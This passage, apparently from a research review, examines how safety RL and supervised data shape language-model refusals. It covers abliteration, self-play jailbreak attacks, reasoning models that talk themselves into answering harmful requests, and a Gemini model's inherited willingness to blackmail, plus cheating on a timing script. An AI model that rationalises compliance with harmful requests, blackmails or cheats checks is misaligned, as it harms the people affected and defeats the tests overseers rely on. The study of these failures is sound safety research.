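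Jia and colleagues may have avoided the problem of tied groups because their algorithm, REINFORCE++, can normalise advantages across a whole batch without having to compare responses to the same prompt. Their reward model also gives graded scores, so a slightly better response can receive a higher advantage even when no response is fully safe.

### Refusals from earlier training

None of these runs used safety demonstrations, but few started with a model that had never seen any. Instruction-tuned models usually learn to refuse before release, and distilled models can learn refusals from their teachers. Good refusal reasoning after RL could therefore have come from these earlier examples, as it could have in the SAVeR² run without a warm-up.

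Earlier training can also affect what RL explores. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that GRPO can reinforce only behavior that a model generates consistently, so habits from safety training limit which behaviors it explores. The study is about models learning harmful behavior, but the same effect would favor familiar refusals in safety RL.

The safety behavior may originate even earlier, in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports adding regular reflections on safety to pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time against the resulting base model and 1.0% against a variant, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model. A base model can therefore start RL with safety behavior that was never demonstrated in fine-tuning.

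Two models can look similarly capable of learning a task before RL begins and still respond differently to the same RL. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a model that saw web text in the last portion of pretraining with one that saw safety text, then gave both the same supervised training. Later RL on arithmetic puzzles made both refuse less, but the model that had seen safety text lost far less of its refusal behavior.

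### Removing refusal before RL

A stricter experiment starts with a model whose refusals have been removed. Abliteration does this with a simple linear edit that deletes the directions associated with refusal from the model's hidden states (*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, 2025). In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied safety RL to an abliterated version of Llama-3.1-8B.

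The cleanest run used RL alone on a fixed set of prompts, half harmful and half harmless. A classifier rewarded safe responses, meaning refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. The model had instructions to reason before answering, but they didn't mention safety.

| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, OR-Bench-Toxic | 1.4% | 80.4% |
| Safe responses, StrongREJECT | 12.1% | 85.8% |
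| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak attacks | 99.1% | 69.5% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 94.4% |

RL therefore restored most refusals of plain harmful requests without demonstrations or a written safety rule, though it did much less against disguised ones. This is stronger evidence of discovery than a run on an ordinary chat model can give, but it doesn't establish it. The edited model gave some safe responses from the start. Even at a rate of 1.4%, answering each of the 13,000 harmful training prompts once would produce about 180 safe responses. Liu and colleagues used REINFORCE++, as Jia and colleagues did, so a rare safe response could gain an advantage over unsafe responses to other prompts. The edit may also have suppressed refusal without erasing what the model had learned about when to refuse.

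Another experiment used self-play, in which one model both writes attacks and defends against them. This keeps the attacks difficult as the defender improves, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved with it. Self-play without any supervised data reduced harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks to 53.6%, compared with 69.5% for training on fixed prompts.

Reasoning traces mainly reduced over-refusal. Without them, self-play reduced harmful responses to 6.2%, but the model answered only 47.0% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. With traces, it answered 91.8% of them. The reasoning may have helped the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, though many more attacks also succeeded with it.

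One printed defender trace gives some reason to doubt the quality of that reasoning. The attack is a request for a phishing scheme aimed at people who have lost their jobs. The trace treats the request as a suspicious job offer, explaining that real recruiters don't ask applicants to invest money and listing warning signs of a scam. The defender detects a problem but apparently misses that the user wants to run the scam. The reward covered only the answer, so it didn't penalise this mistake.

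Liu and colleagues do claim that RL discovered something new on the attacking side. The trained attacker's prompts were much less predictable to the starting model than its own prompts, with a perplexity of 24.7 compared with 8.6, but unusual wording can also raise perplexity. They also had a language model sort the attacks into 35 known tactics, which showed that self-play produced a wider mix than training an attacker alone, but this method can't identify tactics outside the list.

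### Starting from a base model

AlphaAlign-Zero applies the AlphaAlign safety reward, without the helpfulness term, to the base model Qwen2.5-3B. The resulting model was safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had gone through its developer's full post-training. The AlphaAlign-Zero model recognised harmful content early in RL, and its over-refusal rate fell as training continued.

The printed traces are short. In one, a prompt about a fictional contest asks for a "distraction device" and tells the model to open by promising instructions for building a bomb and setting it off in a crowd. In its trace, the model restates the bomb request, calls it dangerous and illegal, and refuses. The other two printed attacks also state the harmful request openly in the required opening. The model had to notice the request despite the story around it, but it didn't have to infer a hidden intention.

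This is the closest published test to safety RL on a model without refusal training, but the template supplied a refusal sentence and told the model to consider safety. The base model, Qwen2.5-3B, had probably also seen chatbot refusals in its pretraining text. The team says that its list of stock phrases, which includes "As an AI" and "As a language model", came from base-model outputs.

Controlling the pretraining data would give a better test. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* uses public checkpoints of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, pretrained on different data mixtures. One mixture used raw text, another used only text that classifiers rated safe, and another included explicit refusal dialogues. Researchers could run the same safety RL on each checkpoint and compare the refusal reasoning that emerged, but no published study appears to have done so.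 Testing whether RL can produce refusal reasoning without earlier examples would require removing from the pretraining text the passages where people and chatbots explain why they won't help. Filtering for safe text can leave those passages in, because it targets harmful material.

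## Comparisons of whole training pipelines, including production models

Outside researchers can rarely control what a large model saw in pretraining, but a developer can stop its own pipeline partway and test the model at that point. These comparisons cover much longer and more varied training than the small safety runs described so far. They are also less precise, because each stage mixes many kinds of data and the results are mostly average scores.

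### Gemini without its later training

The most direct comparison is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), an informal post by the company's interpretability team. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only SFT, using the Gemini data mixture. They compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through RL and other later training, on a public benchmark called ODCV and four further sets of tests:

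- how often the model answers harmful prompts unsafely, and how often it declines harmless prompts that look harmful
- how often it makes the wrong choice in short alignment dilemmas, and how often it seems aware that it is being tested
- how often it cheats when asked to optimise a program that a timing script will measure
- how often various behaviours appear in its responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's platform for developers

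The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, which the team did not expect. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, and that later stages such as RL add little. The cheating result is perhaps the most surprising, because RL is the stage that can reward a model for undetected cheating.

Google DeepMind warns against applying the finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Language models also did much of the grading, and many of the behaviours they flagged in the user data are probably false alarms.

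### What equal scores can locate

A full comparison would need four models: the pretrained model alone, with SFT, with RL, and with both. Google DeepMind compared only the SFT model and the full production model. As a commenter on the post points out, we can't tell how much SFT contributed without a score for the pretrained model. The comparison also didn't include a model that skipped SFT, so we don't know whether RL alone would have produced the same behaviour. In Bansal and colleagues' mathematics experiments, RL applied directly to a pretrained model produced much of the gain that SFT would otherwise have supplied.

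Equal scores show that SFT was enough to bring Gemini's average behaviour to roughly its final level. A team that wants to change how often Gemini refuses therefore has good reason to start with the SFT data, as Google DeepMind plans to do.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence about refusal strategies. Suppose an SFT-only model answers 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts unsafely, and RL teaches it a new way to spot disguised requests that corrects ten of those answers. The unsafe rate falls from 5% to 4%, but the 95% confidence interval around 5% is about ±1.4 percentage points, so the two scores would be hard to tell apart. The Gemini tests also don't sort refusal traces by strategy, so they would not detect a switch from curt refusals to careful ones.

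Two large effects could also cancel out. RL on mathematics and code might weaken refusals, and safety RL might then restore them. The production model would match the SFT-only model even though safety RL had a large effect. Testing this would require a version of the production pipeline without its safety rewards.

### Whether the safety RL was weak

One commenter suggests that Google may simply be bad at safety RL, based on an impression that Gemini behaves worse than Claude or GPT models, which is weak evidence. The commenter adds that the alignment tests may miss the properties that RL changes.

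Better evidence that RL can change safety scores comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One received ordinary RL data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with synthetic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good response, which were used to compute the reward.

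The second model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of alignment, safety and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and its declines on three. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, but the model also improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code.

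So the Gemini result probably reflects Google's particular RL and can't be a general limit on RL's effect on safety scores. But the OpenAI result isn't evidence of discovery either. On held-out conversations testing the same traits, the model trained on ordinary RL data already scored 0.406, against 0.607 for the other model, so good responses were probably already possible. A model that becomes more honest about engineering after training on health may be applying an existing habit more widely. Jagadeesh and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, in which broad traits shape behaviour across many domains.

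### Reinforcement learning passed on through supervised data

Another commenter asks what Google DeepMind counts as SFT, and whether it includes training on another model's outputs. This matters because if an earlier RL-trained model wrote the SFT examples, the SFT-only Gemini has learned indirectly from RL.

The team's next post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), shows that behaviour can pass between models in this way. The post is mainly about why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails, but in one experiment the team trained separate copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. The responses came from different teachers: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and the models that had written Olmo's original data.

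They then tested for three odd traits of Gemini: doubting that the year is 2026 (date confusion), being willing to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user keeps calling its answers wrong. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses but not when the copy learned from Olmo's original responses. Across the named teachers, a student's score on these two traits tended to rise and fall with its teacher's. Distress depended much less on the teacher.

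The team concludes that a behaviour becomes easier to pass on if developers can give it to a teacher model, for example through RL. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* likewise describes synthetic training data as one way a generation of models may pass its values to the next.

None of the three traits is a way of refusing, so the experiment shows that traits can pass from one model to another through SFT data, but not that refusal reasoning has done so. If it has, researchers comparing models within one generation could credit SFT with a strategy that RL had discovered in an earlier generation. To settle this, they would need to know which models wrote the SFT data and how developers had trained those models.

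### How values move through post-training

With open models, researchers can follow training from one checkpoint to the next. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. They asked models 550 questions, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They averaged these probabilities to get a profile of the model's stance, and defined drift as the change in that profile between two checkpoints.

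SFT shifted the models' answers early and by a large amount. After a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration was 0.38 higher, and it had come close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

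The researchers then applied preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, using PPO (an RL algorithm), DPO and a DPO variant called SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues report minimal to no drift with two standard preference datasets, but this slightly understates some of the changes. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, compared with 0.38 from SFT. Most of the other changes were much smaller.

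Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets differ mostly in style and length, so training does little to change the model's stance. Safety RL has the same problem when a curt refusal and a careful one get the same score. To test their explanation, they wrote pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting response was preferred, support for immigration rose by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO. When they rewarded opposition, which was rare after SFT, DPO moved the model only partway toward it.

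PPO still changed almost nothing, whichever side the reward favored. Poor coverage can't fully explain this, because supportive answers were already common and PPO didn't strengthen those either. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. The claim that SFT sets a model's values therefore depends partly on the preference data and the settings that people usually choose.

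Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to give cautious, refusal-like answers. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with RL from human feedback, so some of what SFT taught here may have come from another model's RL.

### What pretraining contributes

Neither study separates the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) addresses this by varying the text about AI in the pretraining data. It finds that text about misaligned AI makes a model behave worse and text about well-behaved AI makes it behave better. Post-training weakens these effects but doesn't remove them.

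OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether the effects of alignment midtraining survive the heavier training of a reasoning model. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs make good choices, and another on the same number of documents in which AIs make bad choices. The third skipped midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

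The results depended on how closely a test resembled the documents:

| Kind of test | Result after reasoning RL |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs | The model with good examples did best and the one with bad examples worst |
| Chat | The two models with extra documents scored alike on five of seven tests, and no worse than the third model on any |
| Agentic tasks, such as coding problems with no honest solution | No significant difference between the three on average |

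Even on the multiple-choice questions, the differences were smaller than in the original study. On the agentic tests, the model with good examples did best on tests of collusion and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents. We can't tell from these averages whether RL erased an effect on agentic behaviour or the documents never had much effect there.

On a chat test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs surprisingly did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent concept in the models, which might help them learn good behaviour during RL. Alignment scores rose during RL on every chat test except one about blackmail, although no reward targeted safety.

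This complicates the Gemini result. Reasoning RL can raise alignment scores without safety rewards, and it can matter more than the documents a model was trained on beforehand. But those documents described how AIs behave and did not demonstrate refusal reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about whether a demonstrated strategy would survive RL. OpenAI also notes that it tried only one kind of document, perhaps too few of them, and that the effects of other material, such as text about the rules a model should follow, might last longer.

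### Mathematics training and refusals

Reasoning RL without any safety reward is also useful because any change it causes in a model's refusals can't come from rewarding safety directly.

Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, find that models mostly keep their refusals after RL on mathematics or code. They tested models before and after this training on five sets of harmful prompts, and did the same for two models trained by SFT on reasoning traces. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points after RL and rose by about 25 after SFT.

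Their theory applies the KL-penalised optimum to safety. They treat the model as choosing a line of reasoning, or path, r, with a chance g(r) of solving the task and a chance s(r) of being safe. If w(r) is the optimum's reward factor, e^(g(r)/β), the change in safety on a prompt is

change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's paths. If the paths that solve tasks are no more or less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If instead half the paths comply with a harmful request and always earn the reward, while the other half refuse and never earn it, the safe share falls from 50% to about 27% when β is 1.

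Training with a mathematics reward includes no requests for help with a crime, so the formula predicts no change on those prompts. But the derivation treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the coupling between prompts that Huang, Xu and Li describe. Because of that coupling, an update that improves algebra could also change a refusal.

The experiments therefore have to carry most of the argument, and they have a problem of their own. These are the results for the 32B models, all trained from the same chat model. The last two columns give the rate of harmful answers on two of the prompt sets:

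| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | BeaverTails | Q-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 13.3% | 9.9% | 10% |
| RL | 82.2% | 16.7% | 15.7% | 12% |
| SFT, OpenThinker | 93.2% | 60.0% | 27.5% | 33% |
| SFT, s1.1 | 91.6% | 53.3% | 50.3% | 45% |

RL barely improved the model's mathematics, while SFT improved it greatly. Training that changes a model so little is less likely to disrupt its refusals. Even so, harmful answers on BeaverTails rose by nearly 6 points after RL, an increase that isn't visible in the overall average. Some 7B models gained a lot from RL without becoming much less safe on average, but they started from pretrained or mathematics-focused models that already gave many more harmful answers.

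The SFT models also learned from different problems, with long traces written by other models. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues removed that difference by applying both methods to the same model and the same mathematics problems. RL produced small gains in mathematics, while SFT produced larger gains but did more damage elsewhere. RL does seem to do less damage, but that may be partly because the model learns less from it.

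### Reasoning a way out of a refusal

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine openly available reasoning models that developers had trained on harmless material such as mathematics, science and code. Before that training, the underlying models complied with fewer than 5% of a set of plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they complied with between 60% and 95%, counting any answer with at least one useful detail as compliance.

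In many of these responses, the model wrote that the request was harmful, then justified helping by supposing that the user might be a researcher or that the question was hypothetical, though nothing in the prompt suggested either. The models could still recognise harm. When asked, three that Yong and Bach checked labelled at least 95% of the requests as unsafe.

The argument also seems to affect what happens next. In 102 traces they had checked by hand, Yong and Bach regenerated the rationalising sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance and lowered an internal measure of perceived harm, while the replacements barely changed either. Most of the swings Ri and colleagues examined had no effect on the outcome, so these sentences may be among the exceptions.

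#### New reasoning or an old habit

This looks like a possible case of discovery, though an unwelcome one. Yong and Bach call the behaviour emergent because they saw no sign of it in the training data. They found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the data for s1.1, a family of models trained on only about 1,000 examples.

That is some evidence for the demonstration test, but searching for phrases can miss the same idea in other words. They also didn't check whether the excuses were already there by sampling the original chat models heavily or asking them to consider the user's possible motives. Giving someone the benefit of the doubt is common in ordinary writing, and chat models need to do it for harmless questions that sound dangerous. Training on mathematics traces teaches a model to keep trying other possibilities when it gets stuck. Applied to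 a harmful request, that habit could easily produce "maybe the user is a researcher". The most likely explanation is new use, in which the models combined two familiar habits in a setting where neither was appropriate.

Safety training is also meant to encourage models to guess at the user's intent. In the football example, this strategy should have led the model to help, but here it led models to help when they should have refused. Which guess the model favours seems to have changed, along with how much weight it gives to the harm it has already identified.

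The best evidence that the excuses were missing from the training data comes from the s1.1 models, which had only SFT, so it doesn't bear on RL. The study lists two of its nine models as trained by RL alone. One, from Nvidia's ProRL project, started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the study compares it with the chat model from before the distillation, so any damage done by the distillation is attributed to RL. The other, UniReason, which was trained on 47,000 mathematics problems, is therefore the clearest sign that RL can also lead to self-jailbreaking.

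This also narrows the conflict with Cho and colleagues. Both studies found large safety losses in s1.1 models, and they disagree mainly about RL, for which Yong and Bach have one clean case. Cho and colleagues' 32B run barely changed the model's mathematical performance and may not have taught it to write long, exploratory traces. If such traces are what weakens refusals, SFT on reasoning examples would weaken them quickly, while RL would do so only once it had changed the model's reasoning enough. Testing checkpoints from a long RL run on both mathematics and refusals would show whether the safety losses begin when the traces lengthen.

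As a remedy, Yong and Bach added only 50 safety examples from STAR-1 to the roughly 1,000 examples used for the 7B version of s1.1, then trained it again from the same chat model. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests. But in about 37% of its safe responses, it still tried to argue for helping and then did not follow that argument. The added examples had mostly changed the conclusion of the reasoning, so anyone who looked only at the refusal rate would have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped arguing for helping.

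## What the evidence implies for choosing supervised data

Yong and Bach showed, by adding 50 safety examples, that a little supervised data can change a model's decisions while leaving much of its reasoning unchanged. Developers preparing a warm start usually want to change both, and they want RL to have good reasoning to reinforce.

Most safety experiments that vary the demonstrations stop after supervised training, and most experiments that continue into RL use mathematics, code or questions about images. Advice on warm-starts for safety RL therefore has to combine these two kinds of evidence.

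### How many strategies to demonstrate

According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SFT is essential when a model can't efficiently produce enough good responses for RL to learn from. A model can refuse often and still use a careful refusal strategy too rarely for RL to learn it. The best evidence on how many demonstrations a rare strategy needs comes from mathematics.

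Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and other copies with SFT alone. They then tested all of them on twelve sets of general reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT usually does worse on such tests, but it also usually gets one solution per problem, while RL here sampled eight. Hou and colleagues removed this disadvantage in stages:

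| SFT data | Examples | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | About 15,000 | Clearly below RL |
| As many correct solutions as RL sampled | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| As many solutions as RL sampled, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |

They attribute the improvement to the range of methods in the data. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138 in all, most of them rare. More of the rare methods appeared at least 100 times in the larger datasets. Models trained on those datasets also used rare methods more often on questions outside mathematics, and solved more questions with them.

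This is suggestive, but the larger datasets also had more examples of everything else, as SFT-Gold did. Formatting may also explain some of the gains. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, one SFT model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so that model was probably not formatting its answers as expected.

Hou and colleagues also prove a result for a very simple one-layer model. If a question has K valid methods, SFT generalises to methods that each make up at least 1/log K of the training answers. On methods that each make up at most 1/K, the trained model is right at most half the time. For 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. At most four methods could reach 22% at once, so the theorem can't be used to set each method's share, but it supports the idea that a few examples of a method are not enough.

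In the same theorem, RL learns every method equally well. But the RL in the proof optimises the exact average reward over all answers, so it can learn from a rare method without sampling it first. In an actual run, the need to sample rare methods is the main obstacle to discovery.

#### Whose responses to use

The best SFT data combined solutions from the RL-trained copy of the model with solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B. With one solution per problem, the best split was 70% from the RL-trained copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B. With 138,000 examples, it was 90% and 10%, and the resulting model generalised better than the RL-trained copy. Hou and colleagues suggest that solutions from a closely related model are easier to learn from, while a modest share from another model adds variety.

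SFT matched RL here partly by copying an RL-trained model, which a team preparing its first warm-start doesn't have. For refusal, the nearest substitute is probably a mixture of the model's own filtered responses, which Lee and colleagues used in ThinkSafe, and a smaller share of responses from a stronger model. Nobody appears to have tested that mixture as a warm-start for safety RL.

Supervised data for safety should not include unsafe responses, even though the mathematics recipe included incorrect solutions. About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong answers, and Hou and colleagues suggest that these still helped because many of their steps were sound. But an unsafe response may contain usable instructions for causing harm, and SFT would make the model more likely to write them.

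### How long to train on the demonstrations

Developers often start RL from the supervised checkpoint with the highest pass@1. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case where this rule picked the worst option. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved five checkpoints and ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each. The results are averages over three random seeds:

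| Passes through the SFT data | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Longer SFT also made the model's next-token choices less varied. Aphale and Liu argue that the rollouts in a group then became too similar for GRPO to learn from. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of g rollouts has no differences in reward with probability

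(1 − p)^g + p^g

where p is the chance that one rollout succeeds. For groups of eight, more than half are tied when p is below 8.3% or above 91.7%. The most heavily trained model fell to a success rate of 2% during RL, where 85% of groups are tied.

Ties can explain why that model did not recover, but not why it got worse initially. At its starting success rate of 18.7%, the formula predicts ties in only about 19% of groups. The gap between checkpoints was also much smaller in a more thorough test after RL, with 128 samples per problem. Pass@10 was 59.7% for the lightest SFT and 55.3% for the heaviest, and the checkpoint trained for 1.9 passes scored highest, at 64.3%. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates above 35% and reached similar scores from every checkpoint.

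Simply making outputs more random didn't help. Aphale and Liu retrained the heaviest checkpoint with label smoothing, which moves a little probability to every possible token. Its pass@1 before RL rose to 60%, but its best pass@10 during RL was only 21.4%. For refusal, varying the wording likewise does little to make up for a lack of different strategies.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same reversal in mathematics, where stronger SFT checkpoints sometimes perform worse after identical RL. It attributes this to the mismatch between the demonstrations and the responses the model generates during RL. Reweighting the SFT loss to correct for this mismatch raised pass@8 after RL by up to 30 percentage points on AIME 2025.

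#### Measuring whether RL will have something to learn from

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, measured informative groups directly in a 4B model that answers questions about images. They added a stage between SFT and RL in which the model learned to write responses that a second model could not tell apart from Gemini's. Before RL, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from three versions of the model:

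| Starting point | Informative groups | Success rate before RL | Average test score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 70.8% | 44.3% | 63.8 |
| After SFT | 64.1% | 39.7% | 61.8 |
| After SFT and the extra stage | 75.4% | 40.6% | 66.2 |

The final scores rank in the same order as the informative groups, not the success rates. RL also did better with no further SFT than after SFT on about 1.4 million examples. Running RL for longer after SFT did not close the gap.

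One run of each of the three versions isn't enough to show that informative groups caused the improvement. The comparison also favours the version with the extra stage, because Wang and colleagues kept only RL prompts that the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time after that stage, then used the same prompts for all three versions. Still, the share of informative groups takes little compute to measure before RL, and here it was a better guide than accuracy.

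The closest evidence from safety training is Kim and colleagues' comparison of light and heavy warm-starts, in which the middle setting did best after RL. A safety team could reasonably save several checkpoints, measure informative groups and strategies at each, and try a short RL run from the best two or three.

### Selecting examples the model can already learn from

Once a team has more safety examples than it needs, it can choose among them by looking inside the model. Yin and colleagues used the refusal cliff, the sudden drop in a probe's refusal score just before a model answers. They scored each training prompt by

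misalignment score = refusal score on the plateau − refusal score at the end

and trained on the prompts with the largest drops. From 40,000 examples they selected 700, or about 1.7%. These are the rates of harmful answers for two distilled models:

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B / 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| Everything | 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
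| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,600 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| Chosen by refusal cliff | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

The small set produced most of the safety gain and reduced general reasoning ability slightly less than the full set did. But the comparison doesn't include a random set of 700 examples, so selecting examples by the cliff may explain little of this result. The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal.

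The misalignment score is better suited to repairing a behaviour the model already has than to teaching one it lacks. If a prompt's refusal score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, its misalignment score is 0.7. If the refusal score never rises above 0.3 and ends at 0.2, the misalignment score is only 0.1, even though the model may have failed to notice any harm. Selecting prompts with the largest drops would therefore tend to leave out the requests for which the model most needs a new strategy.

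### Which reasoning to leave in the traces

A response can end in a safe answer and still be a poor demonstration. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses to harmful prompts, plus responses to 100 harmless prompts. A safety classifier had approved all 1,000 responses to the harmful prompts, but the models improved less than expected. For the 7B distilled model, the PAIR attack's success rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

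Reading the traces, the researchers identified five risky patterns:

- the reasoning never recognises the request as harmful
- it wavers over whether to carry out the harmful request itself
- it rejects the harmful request but wavers over the framing, such as a persona the user has asked for
- it adds harmful details while explaining the danger
- the answer contradicts the reasoning

The classifier removed many examples of the other patterns, but the share of traces that wavered over the framing doubled from 33% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues then compared training sets of 250 examples each. Removing every pattern except this wavering did not help, but removing the wavering as well reduced successful attacks from 45% to 21%.

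Filtering out all five patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers changed the instructions for generating it. The "improved" instructions told DeepSeek-R1 to assess the risk, refuse harmful requests at once and not look for another way to comply. They also tried short traces, traces that check a fixed list of harm categories, and refusals with no reasoning. These are the averages across the four models:

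| Demonstrations | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary DeepSeek-R1 traces | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| "Improved" traces | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short traces | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Fixed list of harm categories | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Refusals with no reasoning | 31.5% | 4.8% |

Some reasoning clearly helped, but long reasoning was unnecessary for these tests. The attack tests started from only 50 questions, all openly harmful before any disguise, so they don't show whether a short trace is enough when the right decision is unclear.

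This advice is in tension with the case for breadth. An instruction to refuse at once produces uniform traces, and a model trained on them may give RL few alternatives to reinforce. Kim and colleagues kept some unsafe demonstrations in their warm-start data because they expected RL to sort good reasoning from bad. Zhang and colleagues stopped after SFT, so their models had no later training stage to correct bad patterns they had learned.

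A sensible compromise is to include traces that compare a harmful and a harmless reading of an ambiguous request, choose one and stick to it, but to exclude traces that waver. This keeps a useful strategy without teaching the model to reconsider its decision because of a persona. One way to test this would be to train one copy of the model on uniform traces and another on traces that compare readings, then give both the same safety RL. No published study appears to have done this.

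### Requests whose harm is not stated

If all the demonstrations respond to plainly worded harmful requests, a model may learn to recognise the wording. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They used the 7B distilled model and two safety-trained versions of it, one trained on STAR-1 and the other with a method called SafePATH. Some tests stated the harmful request in full, while others required the model to infer it by combining information from different places.

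| Model | Unsafe when harm is explicit | Unsafe when harm is inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |
| SafePATH | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |

Both methods helped with inferred harm, but much less reliably than with explicit harm. They also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts, so some of the improvement on inferred harm may come from a general tendency to refuse. The finding on harmless prompts also fills a gap in Jia and colleagues' STAR-1 experiments, whose safety benchmarks contained no such prompts.

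After training on Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations with traces containing safety reasoning written on request, the same 7B model refused only 5% to 12% of harmless XSTest prompts. But the training data included 100 other XSTest prompts, so the model had been trained on very similar questions. Harmless prompts from a different source would be a fairer test.

These results favour a warm-start on pairs of requests that share most of their wording but differ in the user's aim. Some pairs should require the model to connect several facts to see the difference. Safety experiments suggest that such examples are needed, although Fu and colleagues did not train a model on them.

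### Replacing bad examples instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Flash suggest that deleting the demonstrations that show an unwanted habit often fails to prevent a model from learning it. After finding that the model had picked up date confusion and a willingness to blackmail from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, the team searched the 10,000 responses for the ones responsible.

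For date confusion, they identified 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the trait, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with those from Olmo's original data removed the trait. The same happened for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. In the reverse experiment, using Gemini's responses on just one of these subsets and Olmo's everywhere else was enough to produce the corresponding trait.

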